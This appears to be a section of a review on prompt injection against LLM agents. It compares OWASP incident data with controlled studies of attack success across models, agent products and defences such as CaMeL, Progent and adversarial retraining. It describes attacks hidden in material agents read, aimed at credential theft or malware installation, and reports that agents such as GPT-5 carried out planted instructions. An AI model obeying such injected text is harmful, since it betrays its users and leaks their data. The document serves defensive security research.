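All these reviews depend on what testers choose to publish, which may make the field look more focused on models than it is. Academics can freely write about their tests of a public chatbot, while a company that finds a flaw in its own permissions can fix it without disclosing it. Google told NIST that many flaws need no public report unless users have to act or an attack exploiting the flaw has already affected them.

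Even a finished report sometimes stays private. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant in a red-teaming exercise held the previous autumn writes that the team documented the vulnerabilities it found and the attacks it used, but that the report was never published. The public learned of the work from a *Wired* story the following August.

Reviewers' selection rules can narrow the evidence further. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, limits its analysis of experiments to studies that released something others can inspect, such as code or attack prompts. It warns that any gaps it finds may reflect that selection. The rule makes the experiments easier to check, but a company's confidential test of a live agent would rarely qualify.

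The number of papers about a flaw does not indicate how much harm it causes. Jailbreaks are easy to study because anyone with access to a chatbot can try one, but testing how a company's agent handles its customers' data usually requires the company's permission.

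## What incident records and controlled tests show about prompt injection

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) now has a record of what has gone wrong in real products, which is a useful check on published research. OWASP is best known for its Top 10 lists, which rank the most serious risks in a type of software so that developers know what to fix first. It released the third edition of its list for applications built on large language models on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

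Practitioners' votes alone decided the ranking in earlier editions. For the new one, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the project's co-founder, told the security company ReversingLabs that automated classifiers sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail. The vote still counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because OWASP did not want a single noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

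The table shows four of the ten risks. The ranks and comparisons come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by the security company Invicti that quotes the OWASP document at length.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | What the incidents alone suggested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Outside the top ten |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Same as the vote |
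| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close to the vote |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the top, though the vote put it near the bottom |

OWASP presumably weighted scores rather than ranks, so a big enough lead in the vote could make up for a low position in the incidents. Prompt injection would have lost first place if OWASP had averaged the ranks, because first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents gives a weighted average no better than 3.5, while second in both gives 2.

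### Why so few recorded injections?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Security teams know about prompt injection and work hard to stop it, so few clean exploits reach a public database. On this view, the count understates the risk.

This may be right, but the count would be just as low if practitioners overrated the risk or if victims rarely noticed attacks. In the public competition described earlier, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, most scenarios required attackers to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final answer, and 8,648 attempts still succeeded. A database might also file an injection under its consequence, such as a data leak.

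OWASP can't choose between these explanations from a count of recorded incidents, because the count doesn't show how many injections products block or whether poorly defended products suffer more of them. Microsoft's tests of agents show that the attack works, but not how often criminals use it.

OWASP is also less sceptical of its data when the count is high. It takes the many misinformation incidents as a sign that practitioners underrate the problem. But reporting could distort that count too, because anyone who knows the facts can spot a false answer, while tracing an injection takes technical work.

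Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are improving at detecting them. If so, any defences keeping the number of incidents down are probably outside the model. That would support the red-teamers' claim about whole products, but the incident data can't confirm it.

### Excessive agency

Excessive agency better supports the claim. An application has this flaw when its developer gives the model more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job requires. An email assistant that only needs to read messages might also be able to delete them, or to send replies without asking. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends fewer tools, tools that do less, and narrower permissions. Developers can make all of these changes to the product without changing the model.

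Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that expert judgement matches the incidents most clearly on excessive agency. The usual explanation for its rise is that agents have become common. An agent may act on a bad answer that a chatbot would only give to the user. OWASP applies the same reasoning to misinformation, whose causes include the model making things up. A false statement does more damage if a product uses it to decide what to do next.

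OWASP therefore generally advises developers to make sure that nothing important breaks when an attacker succeeds, and to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity-software company, told ReversingLabs that an agent's credentials should give it access only to what it needs and expire quickly. A fooled agent might then expose one record instead of a whole database. Hayes argues that a permission check, unlike the model, gives the same result every time.

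Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees in principle but fears companies will respond by adding more and more approval steps. An agent produces new behaviour each time it runs, so nobody can approve it all in advance. Maccherone would put more effort into detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. He also thinks an agent with too little freedom will be worse at finding and fixing its own security gaps.

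According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders say they can now back their advice with evidence. The incidents show that agents with too much power cause harm, but they can't show how much a given restriction helps. Measuring that requires comparing similar products with and without the restriction.

### Many models in the same agent

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came close to isolating the model's share of the risk by putting 19 models into the same simple agent, which could run one command at a time on an isolated computer. The agent had 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs or setting up software. The researchers wrote 56 attacks, such as attempts to steal credentials or install malicious software, and hid them in material the agent would read as it worked.

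In 26,220 runs without added defences, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a spending limit cut its runs short. The other models' rates ranged from 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fivefold difference.

More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5's rate was 26.3%, about three times that of the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request, which it completed in 94.3% of attacked runs. The public competition's organisers also found only a weak link between capability and resistance, and concluded that a model's family and training mattered more.

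These rates are approximate. GPT-4o-mini classified each attack as a success or failure, and in a sample that people also checked, it missed 24 of the 60 successes they found. The sample was chosen to include many difficult cases, so the error rate over all runs is probably lower.

The attacks in this study were also fixed, so the rates may be too low for an attacker who adapts, as they were in the *BrowseSafe++* tests. *IterInject* (2026) tested four models on 248 cases each with an attack that revised itself after every failure. The first version succeeded in one case against GLM-5.1 and eight against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Revision raised the totals to 86 (35%) and 237 (96%).

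### The same model in another agent

The agent's task mattered as well. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, average success ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical-writing task. The range was wider across tasks than across models, although not every task included every model or attack.

The researchers then replayed 456 successful attacks with the same model and task, but in Claude Code or Codex CLI. These are coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that give the model structured tools instead of a bare command line. Only 102 of the attacks (22.4%) succeeded again.

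The drop looks like strong evidence that the product matters, but it probably overstates how much. Nguyen and colleagues replayed only successful attacks, and some of those might have failed on a second try in the simple agent too. When the competition's organisers reran winning attacks on the same models, many failed. The replay also left out attacks that failed in the simple agent but might have worked in the commercial ones.

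Some of the models also completed few user tasks in the new agents. GPT-4o-mini completed the user's task in 20.5% of runs in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% across all its attacked runs in the simple agent. The mix of tasks differed, but a model that struggles to operate its tools may fail to carry out the attacker's instructions as well as the user's.

### One model with different safeguards

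A cleaner way to measure the product's share of the risk is to keep the model and tasks fixed and change only the protection around them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in AgentDojo, a public test of agents doing office, banking and travel tasks. The researchers ran five fixed attacks on each of 420 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, for a total of 2,100 attempts per row below. The last row shows the same model after they retrained it to resist injections.

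| Protection | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
| Mark outside text as data (Spotlighting) | 29.14% | 43.33% | 57.73% |
| Repeat the user's request (Sandwiching) | 17.10% | 49.14% | 60.82% |
| Discard text that a classifier flags (PIGuard) | 3.33% | 33.76% | 63.92% |
| Plan actions before reading outside text (CaMeL) | 1.71% | 37.05% | 57.73% |
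| Retrain the model (PIPETTE) | 0.48% | 57.86% | 64.95% |

CaMeL is close to what OWASP recommends. One copy of the model plans the work from the user's request alone, and another, which has no tools, reads the outside text. Attack success fell to about a twentieth of its original level with the model unchanged. But the agent finished fewer of its users' tasks, because some legitimate work depends on what the agent reads along the way.

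Retraining did better on every measure, but it is the researchers' own method, and these attacks were not tailored to any of the defences. The researchers tried adaptive attacks only on retrained models, so their tests don't show whether CaMeL or retraining holds up better against a persistent attacker.

Nguyen and colleagues got a very different result for product safeguards. They tested a simplified version of CaMeL and another permission system, Progent, with five models and 200 pairs of attacks and tasks per model. Neither system measurably reduced attack success. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Progent was associated with a rise in attack success from 6.5% to 27.1%. GPT-4o-mini also completed fewer of its tasks under Progent, 17% compared with 54% without it. Retraining again worked better. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, cut attack success from 25.8% to 11.5%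 in the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% in the larger one.

Part of the explanation may be how the researchers counted successful attacks. Their judge marked an agent as compromised if it adopted the planted instructions, and the guide for human checkers counted even unsuccessful attempts to follow them. A permission system blocks the resulting command but doesn't stop the model from adopting the instructions, so the judge could record a successful attack even when the safeguard had worked.

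The agent's tools probably mattered too. Nguyen and colleagues had to adapt both systems to an agent that types free-form commands, and they limit their conclusion to those adaptations. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent where it could control separate, named tools. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a messaging application, 19% in banking and never in an office workspace. With it, the paper reports an average success rate of 4.2%, and 2.6% for an attack designed with Progent in mind. Rules are easier to write for a tool that sends messages than for a command line, which can send them in many different ways. Giving an agent a command line it doesn't need is an example of excessive agency, and it may also make the agent harder to restrict.

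Some product safeguards still depend on the model's cooperation. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, developers' instructions to ignore commands in outside material cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on an especially vulnerable set of tasks. The effect on usefulness varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 percentage points more of its tasks, while Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 points fewer.

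That protection might not survive an attacker who adapts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defensive set-ups, learning from each response. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it held up, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This strongly supports OWASP's advice, though stopping a secret from leaking is easier than judging whether an agent should pay an invoice.

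### When more attacks produced a weaker agent

Developers often use red teaming to improve the model itself, by collecting attacks that work and training the model to resist them. A study by He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection gives better protection. It used two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and the one introduced in *PISmith* (2026), on the same 560 practice tasks.

PISmith succeeded against Qwen3-4B on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. They then tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. Two of the attacks adapted, making up to about 250 attempts per task.

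The copy trained on more attacks did worse. Its highest attack success rate across the three attacks was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. He and colleagues think PISmith kept finding variations on a few strategies, so the model learned to resist those and remained vulnerable to others. Their measure of how many strategies each collection covered supports this, since it stopped rising early for both tools.

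Both copies had received training, so the result doesn't show that training made an agent weaker than it was before. The gap was 19 tasks against 11, and Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model on them. In the other three comparisons, the larger collection also did worse twice, but only by one or two tasks, and did better once, by one task.

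The safer copy, however, completed fewer ordinary tasks (54.64%) than the copy trained on more attacks (60.82%) or the original model (61.86%).

Collecting many attacks was not itself the problem. He and colleagues built a third tool that was rewarded for finding new strategies, and it collected the most attacks, 8,299. The same kind of training on that collection reduced the highest success rate to 20%. The number of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of how much a red team has learned about a model.

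Training can also make attacks much less successful when attackers adapt. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the full PIPETTE method cut the success rate of the stronger adaptive attack from 92.5% to 10%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 50.52% to 49.48%. *SecPO* (2026) reports that adversarial training reduced adaptive attack success by an order of magnitude with almost no loss of usefulness. The paper presents this training as an addition to safeguards in the product, not a replacement for them.

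### Do models or designs make more difference?

The answer depends on which models and designs the researchers chose. In the public competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant. Success rates varied much less between kinds of agent, from 2.51% for coding agents to 4.82% for agents using other tools. But these agents did different kinds of work, and the organisers did not compare a weak design with a strong one. Some of the safeguards that He and colleagues put around Qwen3-4B barely helped, while CaMeL stopped almost every attack.

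The studies' percentages measure different things. The competition's 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 is the share of all attempts that succeeded, while the 92.5% for GPT-OSS-20B is the share of tasks on which at least one of up to 248 attempts succeeded.

Testing every model with the same attack can still favour some of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, and warns readers to compare models carefully because Gray Swan trained the attacker against Anthropic's Claude models. An attacker trained against one company's models may be better at finding weaknesses in those models than in others.

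The model and the rest of the product may not contribute fixed shares of the risk. Nguyen and colleagues tested a safeguard that rewrote outside text in neutral language before the agent read it. The attack success rate fell by 16.3 percentage points on average across five models, but rose by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. A developer who tested that safeguard with one model could make the product less safe by switching to another model and leaving the design unchanged.
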